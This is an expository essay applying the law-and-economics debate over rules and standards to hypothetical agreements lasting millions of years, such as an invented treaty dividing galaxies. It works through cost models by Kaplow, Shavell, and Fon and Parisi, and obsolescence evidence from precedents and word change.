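# Fixed definitions or intent-based clauses in agreements meant to last millions of years

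## What rules, standards and very long agreements are

A rule is a term in a law or contract whose meaning is settled during drafting, so that anyone who applies it later only has to find the facts. A standard is a general term whose meaning is left to the court or other body that hears the first dispute over it. In law and economics, the field that studies legal arrangements by their costs and incentives, the best-known account of when each form works better is by Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School.

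That work mostly concerns laws and contracts that last years or decades. Some researchers now take seriously the idea that people could divide other galaxies among themselves and use advanced technology to enforce the division for millions of years. The drafter of such an agreement would also have to choose between rules and standards, but would lack several of the things that limit the damage from a bad choice in ordinary law.

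### When a term gets its content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, illustrated the difference with speed on an expressway. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a court applying it only has to find out how fast the car was going. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, and a court applying it must also decide what speed was too fast. The two forms differ in when someone decides what speed is too fast, and Kaplow's comparison of their costs starts from that difference.

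Montana once enforced something very close to Kaplow's standard. Drivers there had to keep to a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions, and *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a Montana Supreme Court case, shows how that worked. In March 1996 a patrol officer ticketed Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour in a nearly new Camaro, in daylight, on a dry road with almost no traffic. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been safe. When the court put that question to the state's attorney general during argument, he could not give a number either. He said it would depend on the conditions and on the judgment of whichever officer was there, and the state had about 190 officers on the road. The court struck the provision down as too vague. Its constitutional objection concerned criminal penalties, so it does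 not apply directly to private agreements, but the attorney general's answer is still relevant to them because it shows that the lawful limit did not yet exist when Stanko chose his speed.

Montana soon went back to a numerical limit of 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, as Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported, but kept the standard too. Under Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023), the limit on interstates outside the larger towns is 80 miles per hour, and drivers must still slow below that to whatever is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road.

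Most terms are mixtures like this one. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) treats the distinction between rules and standards as a matter of degree. A law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply is a standard if a court decides afterwards which substances are hazardous, and a rule if legislators list them. A partial list, or a set of criteria, falls in between. The distinction depends on how much people can know about the law's content before they act, so the wording alone doesn't settle it. If everyone knows that courts will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the open-ended ban works almost exactly like a list.

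### Detail is a separate choice

Kaplow distinguishes when a term gets its content from how much detail that content has. He thinks the assumption that rules are crude and standards are subtle confuses the two. An example from an earlier article on regulation shows why the distinction is needed.

In 1983 Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, considered how a regulator might decide when airline pilots must stop flying. The regulator's aim is that a pilot should retire once the expected cost of the accidents he might cause, meaning their risk multiplied by their consequences, exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver wrote three versions of the requirement:

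- Model I: nobody may fly a commercial airliner after his sixtieth birthday. (This was very nearly the actual American regulation.)
- Model II: nobody may fly one if he poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Model III: nobody may fly one if he falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and much else.

Models I and III are both rules, since the regulator fixes their content in advance, though Model I fits in a line and Model III fills pages. Model II is a standard, and nobody can tell from reading it how complex it is, because that depends on who applies it. A medical board with enough time might weigh everything in Model III's tables, while a busy examiner might just glance at the date of birth. Diver points out that if everyone who used Model II came to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than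 60", it would be just as clear as Model I and just as crude.

None of the three models is clearly best. Model I leaves no doubt about who is affected, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may pass some who should not. Model II seems to match the regulator's aim, but only if readers interpret "unreasonable" as the regulator did, and different readers will interpret it differently. Model III may sort pilots accurately but is hard to use. Adding exceptions to Model I does not help much. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts fit sixty-year-olds, someone has to decide who is fit, and that tends to produce more fixed cutoffs, as in Diver's mock proposal to exempt those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes.

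Kaplow adds that a decision made later is not necessarily a careful one. Tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay, and nobody commissions expert studies in a minor negligence case. A drafter therefore has to decide separately how detailed a clause should be and whether to settle its content now or leave it to a judge. If a short definition fails, it may have lacked detail, and a longer definition may fix the problem without involving a judge.

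### From laws to agreements between moral views

Kaplow notes that private contracts raise the same issue, because the parties can spell out contingencies or leave provisions open. In an agreement, a rule takes the form of a fixed definition, in which the text states what a term covers. A standard can take the form of an intent-based clause, under which a term covers whatever serves the signatories' purpose, or whatever they would have judged it to cover. These two can differ, since people misjudge what serves their own purposes. The interpreter is whoever applies the term to a case, whether a court, a committee, a single person or a machine.

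The meaning of a term matters a great deal when the parties want different things for moral reasons. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the meat industry. Her friend Paul thinks animals do not matter morally, eats meat because it is convenient, and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to poverty charities. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Ord's definition also includes deals where one side simply wants the money. He reserves "pure moral trade" for cases where both sides think the result is morally better.

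Such a trade goes ahead only if each party prefers it, by its own moral view, to what would happen otherwise. Whether they do depends on what the words of the deal turn out to mean. Suppose Paul goes on eating fish. If Victoria meant the deal to cover fish, she may now be keeping her side of a deal she would not have made. They could have prevented this with a fixed definition ("no flesh of any animal, fish included") or with an intent-based clause ("eat in the way that spares animals the most suffering"). The ambiguity hardly matters between friends, because in Ord's story they check in with each other once a year and either can end the deal at any time.

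### Why anyone would sign for millions of years

Researchers on the long-term future are interested in much larger deals. Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the future. Its paper *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get a future close to the best it can conceive.

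Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) would make it feasible to store a detailed set of goals without error and to run institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) extends the argument to treaties, claiming that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely if each could verify that the other's military and law-enforcement machines were loyal to the text. Both are claims about what is possible, and both assume that people learn to give such machines the goals they intend.

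Some agreements may become impossible if the parties wait until they understand the matter better. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such agreements to insurance, which nobody can buy once the house has burned down. Two powers that do not know which of them will come out ahead may both prefer to share, but the one that does come out ahead will lose interest. The article also warns that people may commit themselves to enormous terms before they are wise enough to choose them. Signing early therefore means writing definitions while the signatories know little about the world in which interpreters will apply them.

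### An invented agreement

An invented agreement between two invented parties, the Settlers and the Wardens, illustrates the choice. The Settlers want as many flourishing lives as possible, and the Wardens want large regions of the universe left wild. Without a deal, the Settlers would spread wherever they could, the Wardens would try to stop them everywhere, and both would use up a lot of resources.

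The Wardens' outlook has real counterparts. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist strand in space ethics whose supporters want planets and moons kept as intact as possible. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), Elvis and Milligan propose that while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They reason that an economy that has used an eighth of its resources is three doublings from using all of them. At 3.5 percent annual growth, a doubling takes 20 years, so humanity would have 60 years to stop.

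The one-eighth limit is another mixture of rule and standard, because it applies a fixed fraction to whatever counts as "exploitable". Elvis and Milligan exclude the Sun's material, and would also exclude Jupiter's if the planet's gravity made it impossible to use. Jupiter has more mass than all the other planets combined, so an interpreter who excluded it would more than halve the planetary material that counts.

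The invented agreement has three terms. The first divides the galaxies. The second requires the Settlers to send the Wardens energy every year, because the Wardens will have to guard their regions and cannot harvest power there without spoiling them. The third forbids both groups from creating minds that suffer. Here is each term in both forms.

| Term | As a rule (fixed definition) | As a standard (intent-based clause) |
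|---|---|---|
| Territory | The Wardens control the galaxies in Schedule A, which gives the position of each on the day of signing. The Settlers control all others. | Each group controls the galaxies that best serve its purpose in signing. |
| Payment | Every 31,557,600 seconds, the Settlers deliver to the Wardens 1 percent of the energy they captured from stars in that period. | Each year the Settlers give the Wardens enough energy to keep the Wardens' regions wild. |
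| Conduct | Neither group creates a mind that meets any of the criteria for suffering in Schedule B. | Neither group creates a mind that suffers, as the signatories would have judged had they understood the case. |

The rule for payment counts seconds because a year is based on Earth's orbit around the Sun, and in a few million years Earth may not matter to anybody. Somebody will still have to interpret the terms in the left-hand column, such as what it means to "control" a galaxy, or whether energy the Settlers bought from a third party counts as energy they "captured".

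The three terms also differ in how easy their rules are to write. Astronomers could draw up much of Schedule A from existing catalogues. Schedule B needs an account of which physical systems suffer, and there is no agreed account. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about wellbeing. Two people who both accept classical utilitarianism would still have to agree on what wellbeing is and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce it. A drafter could sensibly choose a fixed definition for the territory term and hesitate over one for the conduct term, so the choice should be made separately for each term.

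### What the time scale takes away

If Victoria and Paul disagree about fish, they can ask each other what they meant. The signatories of the invented agreement may be long gone when a dispute arises over what "wild" covers, and the interpreter may have only the text and any records they left with it. Even Elvis and Milligan, who are planning for the whole Solar System, commit themselves only to the people of the next 500 years or so, a period 2,000 times shorter than a million years. They stop there because they think the effects of present actions eventually become too hard to predict.

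Very long agreements may also be impossible to amend. Montana's legislature has amended its speed law sixteen times since enacting it in 1955, roughly once every four years, according to the history printed beneath the law in Montana Code Annotated. Distance alone could make this impossible between galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to the Milky Way, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a proposed amendment and the reply to it would take five million years. The signatories might also rule out amendments deliberately, since a group that fears being the weaker side later has good reason to refuse any procedure for reopening the terms.

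The concepts an agreement relies on can also change. The US Wilderness Act of 1964 describes wilderness as a place where "man himself is a visitor who does not remain". Elvis and Milligan, writing some fifty years later, observe that nowhere on Earth is still wilderness in the sense of a pristine environment, so they settle for a weaker definition, a place where human impact is limited. In 1964 nobody had much reason to ask whether a machine that stays permanently counts as "man himself". The Wardens would need an answer, because they may well guard their galaxies with such machines.

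## Compare the cost of settling a term now and later

The Settlers and the Wardens could settle what "wild" covers before they sign, or leave the question to an interpreter who may never have to answer it. Kaplow's 1992 article analyzes this choice by comparing costs.

### Three stages and three costs

In Kaplow's model, legislators draft a law, people decide how to act under it, and a court applies it to some of those acts. At each stage, somebody may have to spend money working out what the law requires. A rule costs more at the drafting stage, because legislators who want to list hazardous chemicals first have to find out which ones are hazardous. A standard costs more at the later stages. A firm that wants to know whether it may release a chemical has to predict what a court would decide, perhaps with help from a lawyer and a laboratory. If a case comes up, the court has to make its own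 inquiry.

The comparison needs five quantities:

- k is the extra cost of drafting the rule.
- c is the extra cost, for one actor, of getting advice under the standard.
- e is the extra cost of deciding one dispute under the standard.
- n is the number of actors. Each acts once, so n is also the number of acts.
- p is the probability that an act leads to a dispute.

Legislators incur k once, however many people the law governs. Actors may incur c, and courts may incur e, many times or hardly ever.

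### Who buys advice

The extra cost of advice matters only if somebody buys advice, so Kaplow treats three situations separately.

If nobody buys legal advice and people act on their best guess under either a rule or a standard, they behave the same way under both. Drivers are an example, since few consult a lawyer before a journey. The rule then saves money only in court, where the standard costs an extra e in each of np disputes, so the rule is more expensive if k > npe.

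**Everybody buys advice.** A large chemical company will find out what the law requires whichever form it takes. Behaviour is again the same under both forms, but learning the law costs more under the standard. Let D, A and E be the costs of drafting, of advice and of a dispute under the rule. The rule then costs D + n(A + pE) in total. Under the standard, drafting costs k less, while advice costs c more and a dispute e more, which makes (D − k) + n(A + c + p(E + e)). Subtracting one total from the other shows that the rule costs more only if

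k > n(c + pe).

**People buy advice only under the rule.** A small dry cleaner will read a list of approved ways to dispose of solvent but will not commission a study of what the solvent does to groundwater. As a result, fewer people do harm by mistake under the rule, and fewer avoid harmless acts for fear of a penalty. Suppose advice under the rule costs a, and the better behaviour it produces is worth b per act. If disputes stay equally common, the rule costs more only if k > n(b − a + pe). Kaplow notes that when people must pay for all the harm they cause, and courts make no predictable errors, the advice people find worth buying is also worth buying for society. In that case b is at least as large as a, and the rule does at least as well as it would if nobody bought advice.

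Most populations include all three kinds of people. Posner (1997) points out in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that the choice of form then depends on the size of each group and how much it gains. The Settlers and the Wardens are both large groups with a great deal at stake, so they would presumably buy advice under either form. The condition k > n(c + pe) is therefore the natural starting point for their agreement.

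### A break-even of 400 acts

Suppose the rule costs 1,000 more to draft than the standard, but under the standard each act costs 2 more in advice and each dispute costs 50 more in enforcement. The units could be dollars, hours or joules. If one act in a hundred leads to a dispute, the standard costs an average of 2 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.5 more per act. The two cost the same at 1,000 / 2.5 = 400 acts. The standard is cheaper for fewer acts, and the rule is cheaper for more.

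The break-even moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Inputs | Extra cost of the standard per act | Break-even number of acts |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1,000, c = 2, e = 50, p = 0.01 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Drafting ten times as expensive (k = 10,000) | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Advice costs the same under both forms (c = 0) | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Advice gap five times as large (c = 10) | 10.5 | about 95 |
| Disputes ten times as common (p = 0.1) | 7 | about 143 |
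| No disputes at all (p = 0) | 2 | 500 |

Making each dispute ten times as expensive has the same effect as making disputes ten times as common, because p and e appear only as a product. As the last row shows, a rule can pay for itself even if nobody ever goes to court, because people still pay for advice about what they may do. With the original inputs, advice accounts for four-fifths of the extra cost of the standard.

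At first sight, the model strongly supports fixed definitions in very long agreements. Over a million years of yearly payments from the Settlers to the Wardens, an intent-based clause ("enough energy to keep the Wardens' regions wild") would cost the two groups an extra 2.5 million, while working out a definition at signing would cost 1,000. The definition would still be worth writing if it cost two thousand times as much.

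That sum weighs a cost in the distant future the same as a cost today. The signatories might prefer to invest the 1,000 and let their successors pay for advice and disputes out of the returns. At a return of 1 percent a year, a fund of 250 would cover 2.5 a year for ever, so the definition would never pay for itself. The two options cost the same at a return of 0.25 percent. This comparison rests only on what the resources could have earned, and doesn't require caring less about people who live later. But no investment can keep growing for a million years, so assuming a constant rate of return probably makes delay look cheaper than it is.

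### What the first ruling changes

Courts usually follow earlier decisions, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that every interpreter starts from scratch. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partially. Once a court has ruled that a certain solvent is hazardous, the next dry cleaner only has to look up the ruling.

This limits what a standard can cost. If one act in a hundred leads to a dispute, the first dispute will come, on average, at the hundredth act. By then, a hundred actors will have paid an extra 2 each for advice, and the court will pay an extra 50 to decide the case. If the ruling settles the matter completely, the standard costs no more than a rule from then on. The extra cost totals 250 whether the law governs a thousand acts or a billion, so a rule that costs 1,000 to draft remains more expensive.

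But this calculation assumes that a court can spend 50 to settle what would have cost the drafters 1,000. Sometimes it can, because it has to decide only the situation in front of it. If it has to carry out the study the drafters avoided, somebody still pays the 1,000, and the first hundred actors have already spent 200 on advice. Kaplow is sceptical about waiting for precedent for this reason. Lawyers may identify an important open question decades before any court answers it, and that court often knows little more than the legislators did at the start. If the problem was a lack of information, he argues, a study at the outset would usually have worked better than waiting to see which case happened to come to court.

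Waiting saves money when the question may never be disputed. If only 20 acts ever raise it, the chance that any of them leads to a dispute is about 18 percent. Even if the court then has to carry out the full study, the expected cost of leaving the question open is about 220, compared with a certain 1,000 for answering it in advance.

Precedent also has to reach the people it is meant to guide. If an interpreter in the Milky Way ruled on the meaning of "wild", the Settlers in Andromeda would not hear of it for 2.5 million years. An interpreter there would have to make a separate ruling, which might contradict the first. By contrast, the first ships could carry a fixed definition with them.

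### Many acts, few of them alike

Dividing k by the extra cost per act makes sense only if a single answer covers all the acts. Kaplow concludes that rules do best when particular activities are frequent, and standards when behaviour varies so much that any given situation is rare. The law of negligence governs a vast number of accidents, but many of them happen in circumstances nobody would have thought likely beforehand. A legislature that tried to describe them all would waste most of its effort.

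The break-even of 400 acts applies to each kind of act separately. Suppose a term will govern 10,000 acts, 25 times the break-even, divided into 500 kinds of 20 acts each. If working out the right answer for one kind costs 1,000, a complete set of rules costs 500,000. Leaving all 10,000 acts to interpreters costs an extra 25,000, even if no interpreter ever follows an earlier ruling.

Kaplow illustrates the contrast with the disposal of hazardous substances. Thousands of small firms handle dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, and he thinks legislators should specify the permitted disposal methods in advance so that each firm doesn't have to investigate the same few liquids. For substances that hardly anyone uses, he thinks it may not be worth specifying methods in advance.

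The number of court cases is a poor guide to how often a situation arises. A field may produce few cases because harm is unlikely, because nobody detects it, because the parties settle, or because a clear rule lets many people comply easily. In a field with many cases, each may be unlike the others. A drafter has to estimate how many acts will raise the same question, including those nobody will ever dispute.

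Under the conduct term of the invented agreement, the number of questions to settle may differ from the number of minds. Suppose the Settlers create a trillion minds from one design. Whether minds of that design suffer is close to a single question, and answering it once would serve for all trillion acts. If the Settlers tailor every mind to its surroundings, there may be nearly as many questions as minds, too many to answer one by one under Schedule B. The payment term raises much the same question every year. So before wording the conduct term, the drafter would want to know how many designs the Settlers expect to use and how many minds they will create from each.

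### Whether rules have to be crude

A drafter who faces 500 kinds of act can also write one short rule for all of them. This would take little work, but the rule would often give the wrong result. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not, and underinclusive if it misses cases that its purpose covers. They often treat these faults as drawbacks of rules that standards don't share.

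Kaplow replies that this compares a simple rule with a complex standard. How detailed a law is and when its details are settled are separate choices, so legislators could write into a rule every distinction that a judge would draw under the standard, and the two would then cover exactly the same cases. Where rules are cruder, Kaplow attributes this to cost. Legislators bear the cost of working out every distinction they write down, including those that no case will ever call for, while a court bears that cost only for the distinctions in the cases it hears.

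Legislators can also justify spending more on each distinction than a court can in a single dispute. If they expect a rule to govern a million similar acts, spending 100,000 units to get it right works out to a tenth of a unit per act. Kaplow concludes that rules will often be more precise than standards as courts apply them. He adds that precision in court changes behaviour only if people foresaw it. If an interpreter decides, after a thorough inquiry, that a certain kind of mind suffers only when it runs above a certain speed, that distinction will not have helped the Settlers who made such minds without knowing about it.

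His reply works well for the payment term, where the signatories could afford to draft pages of detail about what counts as captured energy. It works less well for cases that the signatories cannot describe. Kaplow's legislators leave out a distinction because it would cost too much to work out. People who signed an agreement today could not list the kinds of mind that might exist in a million years, however much they spent on drafting. For those kinds of mind, k is effectively infinite, and the old complaint about crude rules is correct.

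### Where the numbers would come from

Posner accepts that the model includes the right variables but doubts that anyone can use it. To choose between a rule and a standard, a legislature has to estimate the costs of drafting, advice, and enforcement, and how likely people are to cause harm with and without advice. If its hearings are thorough enough to reveal all this, they will also reveal what the law should say, and the legislature may as well write the rule. If it wants to hold narrower hearings, it has to decide whether those are worth their cost. That decision also takes investigation, which may not be worth its cost either, and so on without end.

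He adds that real lawmakers don't reason this way. Legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. Courts announce a rule when past cases agree and use a standard when they are few or inconsistent. This is a stronger objection to the model as a description of how lawmakers behave than as advice, which Posner acknowledges is what Kaplow was offering.

The regress is often less serious for a drafter than it sounds, because the inputs to the choice can be much easier to estimate than the content of the term. The Settlers and the Wardens can know that a payment will fall due a million times without knowing what percentage would be fair. If k and n(c + pe) differ by a factor of a thousand, a rough guess will show which is larger. If they are nearly equal, the wrong choice costs little more than the right one. Posner's objection is strongest for the conduct term, because nobody can estimate the cost of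 writing a correct account of suffering without knowing a good deal about what that account would look like.

He also argues that people who cannot tell what a standard forbids may avoid anything that might look bad to a court, a harm that Kaplow's comparison of drafting, advice and enforcement costs leaves out. His example, from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is the Soviet campaign of the early 1960s against imported motorcycle helmets. No law banned the helmets, but official disapproval led riders to wear them only at night. Posner infers that a standard may be a mistake even for conduct so rare that few disputes will arise. Kaplow notes a similar effect in negligence law, where uncertainty may make people too careful, though very great uncertainty can make them too careless. The Settlers might abandon whole families of minds that an interpreter would have allowed. By their own moral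 view, the flourishing lives they gave up could be worth far more than any savings on drafting.

### Agreements with a trusted interpreter

Kaplow built his model for laws, and he observes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about the costs they impose on the public. The parties to an ordinary contract have less of this problem because they pay for the drafting and for any later advice and disputes. The signatories of a million-year agreement are more like the regulators. They pay for the drafting, but their remote successors pay for the advice and disputes, so the signatories may leave too much open.

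Much of contract law fills gaps that the parties left, which also favours standards. Kaplow suggests that if parties trust a court to fill a gap as they would have wanted, they need little advice about how it will do so and can leave the gap and get on with their business. In the worked example, c would fall from 2 to nearly zero, and the break-even would rise from 400 acts to 2,000. In his 1997 article, Kaplow still expects rules to do better than standards, even in this part of the law, where transactions are frequent.

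*On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (Shavell, 2006) examines trust in the interpreter more closely. In its model, a contract is a list of terms, each of which names an event and what the parties must do if it happens. Every term costs something to write. The court translates the written contract into an interpreted contract and enforces that version. If the interpreted contract is close to what the parties want, they write broad terms and leave gaps. If the court reads contracts literally or in ways the parties dislike, they spend more on detail.

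In one of Shavell's examples, a homeowner orders an oak kitchen floor. In perhaps 3 percent of cases something unusual happens, such as a shortage that delays the oak by six months, and the homeowner would then prefer another hardwood. Listing every such event would cost more than it is worth, so the contract just specifies oak. A court that allows maple during a shortage gives the homeowner what he would have wanted, and it can guess that he would prefer maple to tile because he asked for oak. Shavell proves that, within his model, the best method of interpretation is always better than enforcing every contract as written, because at the least it lets some parties leave out a term they would otherwise have had to write.

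Some homeowners do want oak whatever happens. Shavell therefore recommends an "I really mean it" option that lets the parties tell the court to enforce a particular term exactly as written. The Wardens might use it for the list of galaxies in Schedule A if they fear a clever interpreter more than an occasional bad result.

Some of his assumptions fit the invented agreement better than others. He assumes that the parties never renegotiate, which is unrealistic for most contracts but quite realistic for groups in different galaxies. He also assumes that the court commits to a method of interpretation and that the parties know it when they write the contract, but nobody can yet promise that for a million years. Finally, he assumes that the court knows how common different wishes are among people who make contracts, though not what a particular pair of parties wants. The court can therefore fill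 a gap with the term most of them would want and leave the minority to write their own. An interpreter of the only treaty that divides up the galaxies would have no such population to learn from.

A more basic difficulty is that Shavell's parties share a joint payoff in money, so one action is best for the pair, whereas the Settlers and the Wardens disagree about what is good. If a collision throws out enough gas and stars to form a small new galaxy that is on neither side's list, both groups will want it, and no interpreter can satisfy both. The interpreter could still ask how they would have divided such galaxies when they signed, but each side would have reason to buy advice about the likely answer, so c would no longer be close to zero. If instead the station that receives the Settlers' energy burns out, both groups will want the energy to arrive, and both could trust an interpreter to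 choose another delivery point. Kaplow's point about gaps therefore supports leaving the place of delivery open much more than it supports leaving territory open.

### When the right answer changes after signing

To isolate the effect of timing, Kaplow assumes that the right content of a law is the same before and after people act, so a court applying a standard reaches the answer that legislators would have written into a rule. That is often a reasonable simplification for a law that lasts a few decades, but over millions of years, a definition that was accurate at signing may no longer serve its purpose.

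The cost of this can go into the inequality. Let m be the average loss per act because the fixed definition no longer fits, over and above any loss from mistakes that interpreters would make under a standard. The rule then costs more only if

k > n(c + pe − m).

With the original inputs, c + pe is 2.5. If m is 1, the rule still saves 1.5 per act and breaks even after about 667 acts instead of 400. If m is 2.5 or more, the rule never breaks even, and above 2.5 each further act adds to the loss.

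Kaplow argues that in ordinary law, legislators can revise a rule when they learn something new, as they do with tax codes, and people have clear guidance in the meantime. He points out that rules in heavily regulated fields such as tax and the environment change at least as fast as the way courts apply the negligence standard. Revision keeps m small, but signatories who rule out amendments, or who live too far apart to agree on them, cannot rely on it.

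An agreement's long life also makes the drafting cost almost irrelevant. If we ignore interest, a drafting cost of 1,000 spread over a million yearly payments adds a thousandth of a unit to each. A definition that cost a hundred times as much would add only a tenth of a unit. The choice therefore depends on whether m is larger or smaller than 2.5, and that depends on how quickly the definition goes out of date.

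## Estimate how long a fixed definition will stay accurate

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* that the more precise a rule is, the sooner it goes out of date. A duty to drive with reasonable care makes sense for both horse-drawn wagons and cars, but a rule about the length of the reins makes sense only for wagons. A drafter who wants a definition to last therefore has to decide how precise to make it and estimate how fast the world around it is likely to change.

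### How much detail to write

Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, turned this argument into a model. A legislature chooses a level of specificity, s, to make the following as large as possible:

N·V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N·C(s, σ, κ)

- N is the number of times people apply the law.
- V is the law's average value each time. It rises with specificity, though each further detail adds less, and it falls as the rate of obsolescence, ω, rises.
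- F is the cost of drafting, which the legislature pays once. It rises with specificity, with the complexity of the activity (κ), and with the difficulty of passing a new provision and fitting it into existing law (λ).
- C is the cost of deciding one case. It falls with specificity and with the specialization of the courts (σ), and rises with complexity.

Write V_s, F_s and C_s for the change in each quantity when the law becomes slightly more specific. At the best level of specificity,

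N(V_s − C_s) = F_s.

C_s is negative because detail makes cases cheaper to decide, so both terms in the bracket favour detail. The legislature should keep adding detail until the last piece costs as much to draft as it is worth over all N uses.

To see how the best level, s*, responds to change, Fon and Parisi differentiate this condition:

ds* = [(V_s − C_s)·dN + N·V_sω·dω] / (F_ss + N·C_ss − N·V_ss)

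The denominator is positive because each added detail costs more to draft and helps less than the one before. More frequent use therefore raises the best level of specificity. V_sω, the effect of obsolescence on the value of extra detail, is negative by assumption, so faster obsolescence lowers the best level. If use and obsolescence both increase, as they might in a booming new industry, the best level could rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

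Suppose one more clause costs 100 to draft and saves 0.5 each time people apply the law. If they apply it 300 times, the clause saves 150, which is more than it cost, so it belongs in the law. Now suppose the industry grows and changes faster. People apply the law 600 times, but the clause is out of date in many of those cases and saves only 0.2 on average. It still saves 120 in total, so it should stay. If it saved only 0.1 on average, the total would be 60, and the legislature would do better to leave it out.

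Under the model, the case for detail is also stronger where specialized courts apply the law, and weaker where provisions are hard to pass and amend. Complexity could strengthen or weaken that case, since it makes both drafting and judging more expensive.

Fon and Parisi assume that precise laws age faster, by taking V_sω to be negative, rather than deriving it. They also treat rules and standards as two ends of a single scale of precision, whereas Kaplow separates the amount of detail from when somebody settles it. So their result is most useful to a drafter who has already decided on a fixed definition and wants to know how detailed to make it. It doesn't give a date when a definition will fail.

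### What the civil codes suggest

For evidence, Fon and Parisi count the provisions in three historical European civil codes and two drafts from 2004.

| Code | Property | Contracts and sales | Torts | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 1804 | 194 | 387 | 5 | 26 |
| Italian, 1865 | 278 | 275 | 5 | 26 |
| German, 1900 | 442 | 273 | 30 | 17 |
| Israeli draft, 2004 | 232 | 385 | 54 | 14 |
| European draft, 2004 | not covered | 267 | 62 | 48 |

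Tort law, which deals with accidents and other wrongs, best supports the theory. Roman law under Justinian had many detailed provisions for particular kinds of injury, but the French code covered the whole subject in five articles. Fon and Parisi attribute this to industrialization, which was producing new kinds of accident so quickly that detailed rules would soon have been useless. New kinds of accident have since appeared more slowly, and the recent drafts have 54 and 62 provisions.

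The other columns are less convincing. Fon and Parisi say that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also became more detailed as commerce became more stable, but the Israeli draft has the fewest agency provisions. They explain the pattern in contracts partly by whether a country already had a unified commercial tradition, which is a different theory. With five codes and several possible explanations for each number, almost any pattern could be explained. Fon and Parisi themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

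### How fast precedents lose their value

Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, tried to measure obsolescence directly by treating past court decisions as a stock of capital that loses value as conditions change. A ruling about a collision between two wagons becomes less useful once people drive cars, and a ruling that depends on a particular form of legal action may become worthless when a legislature abolishes that form.

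In a random sample of 658 decisions by the American federal courts of appeals from 1974 and 1975, about one in ten of the total, the cited Supreme Court precedents were 19.1 years old on average. Cited precedents from other courts averaged 9.9 years.

The average age of citations alone exaggerates how fast precedents lose value, because courts write more opinions than they used to, so a larger share of the opinions available to cite are recent. If the stock of precedents grows by 5 percent a year and the average citation is ten years old, the implied loss of value is about 5.5 percent a year, whereas ignoring the growth would give 10 percent. Landes and Posner therefore divided the number of citations to each past period by the number of opinions written in it, then estimated the yearly percentage decline that best fitted the result.

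Across all subjects, precedents from the courts of appeals and other lower courts lost 4.2 percent of their value a year, and Supreme Court precedents lost 3.8 percent. At those rates, a precedent loses half its value in 16 to 18 years. In most fields, the rate was between 2 and 7 percent. Lower-court precedents on civil rights lost 33 percent a year, which implies a half-life of about two years, but that estimate rests on only 43 decisions from a period when the field was growing very quickly.

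The data also offer an indirect test of Ehrlich and Posner's claim. Landes and Posner expected a broad principle of liability to outlast a ruling that railroads must post flagmen at certain crossings. They had no direct measure of breadth, so they assumed that the Supreme Court, which can hear only a few cases, chooses cases with broader implications. In the appeals sample, Supreme Court precedents lost value more slowly than those of other courts in 13 of 16 comparisons.

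Another possible explanation is that lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court. Landes and Posner reply that authority makes a precedent more valuable but not necessarily more durable, just as an expensive computer can become obsolete quickly. In a smaller sample of the Supreme Court's own decisions, both kinds of precedent lost value at the same overall rate, 3 percent. This is consistent with authority explaining part of the difference, but Landes and Posner suggest instead that the Supreme Court cares less about how recent a lower court's decision is.

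Citations to a decision can also decline while its definition stays accurate. Judges may stop citing a sound decision because a newer one repeats it. A ruling clear enough to prevent all further disputes might never be cited, although Landes and Posner think such rulings are rare. And a constant yearly rate, fitted to about a century of cases, is weak evidence about the few precedents that survive longest. If some precedents are durable and others fragile, the fragile ones disappear first and the average rate of loss slows. Extending 4.2 percent a year over a million years therefore wouldn't show that nothing could survive. The rate is better evidence about the first few decades, and it suggests that a typical legal formula needs attention within a generation.

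### Words and constitutions

Evidence on language covers longer periods. Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of Word-Use Predicts Rates of Lexical Evolution Throughout Indo-European History*, compared the words for 200 basic meanings in 87 languages to estimate how often each meaning acquires a new, unrelated word. This happens less than once in 10,000 years for meanings such as "two" and "who", and up to nine times for "dirty". Common words last longer, and frequency of use accounts for about half of the variation in how often words are replaced.

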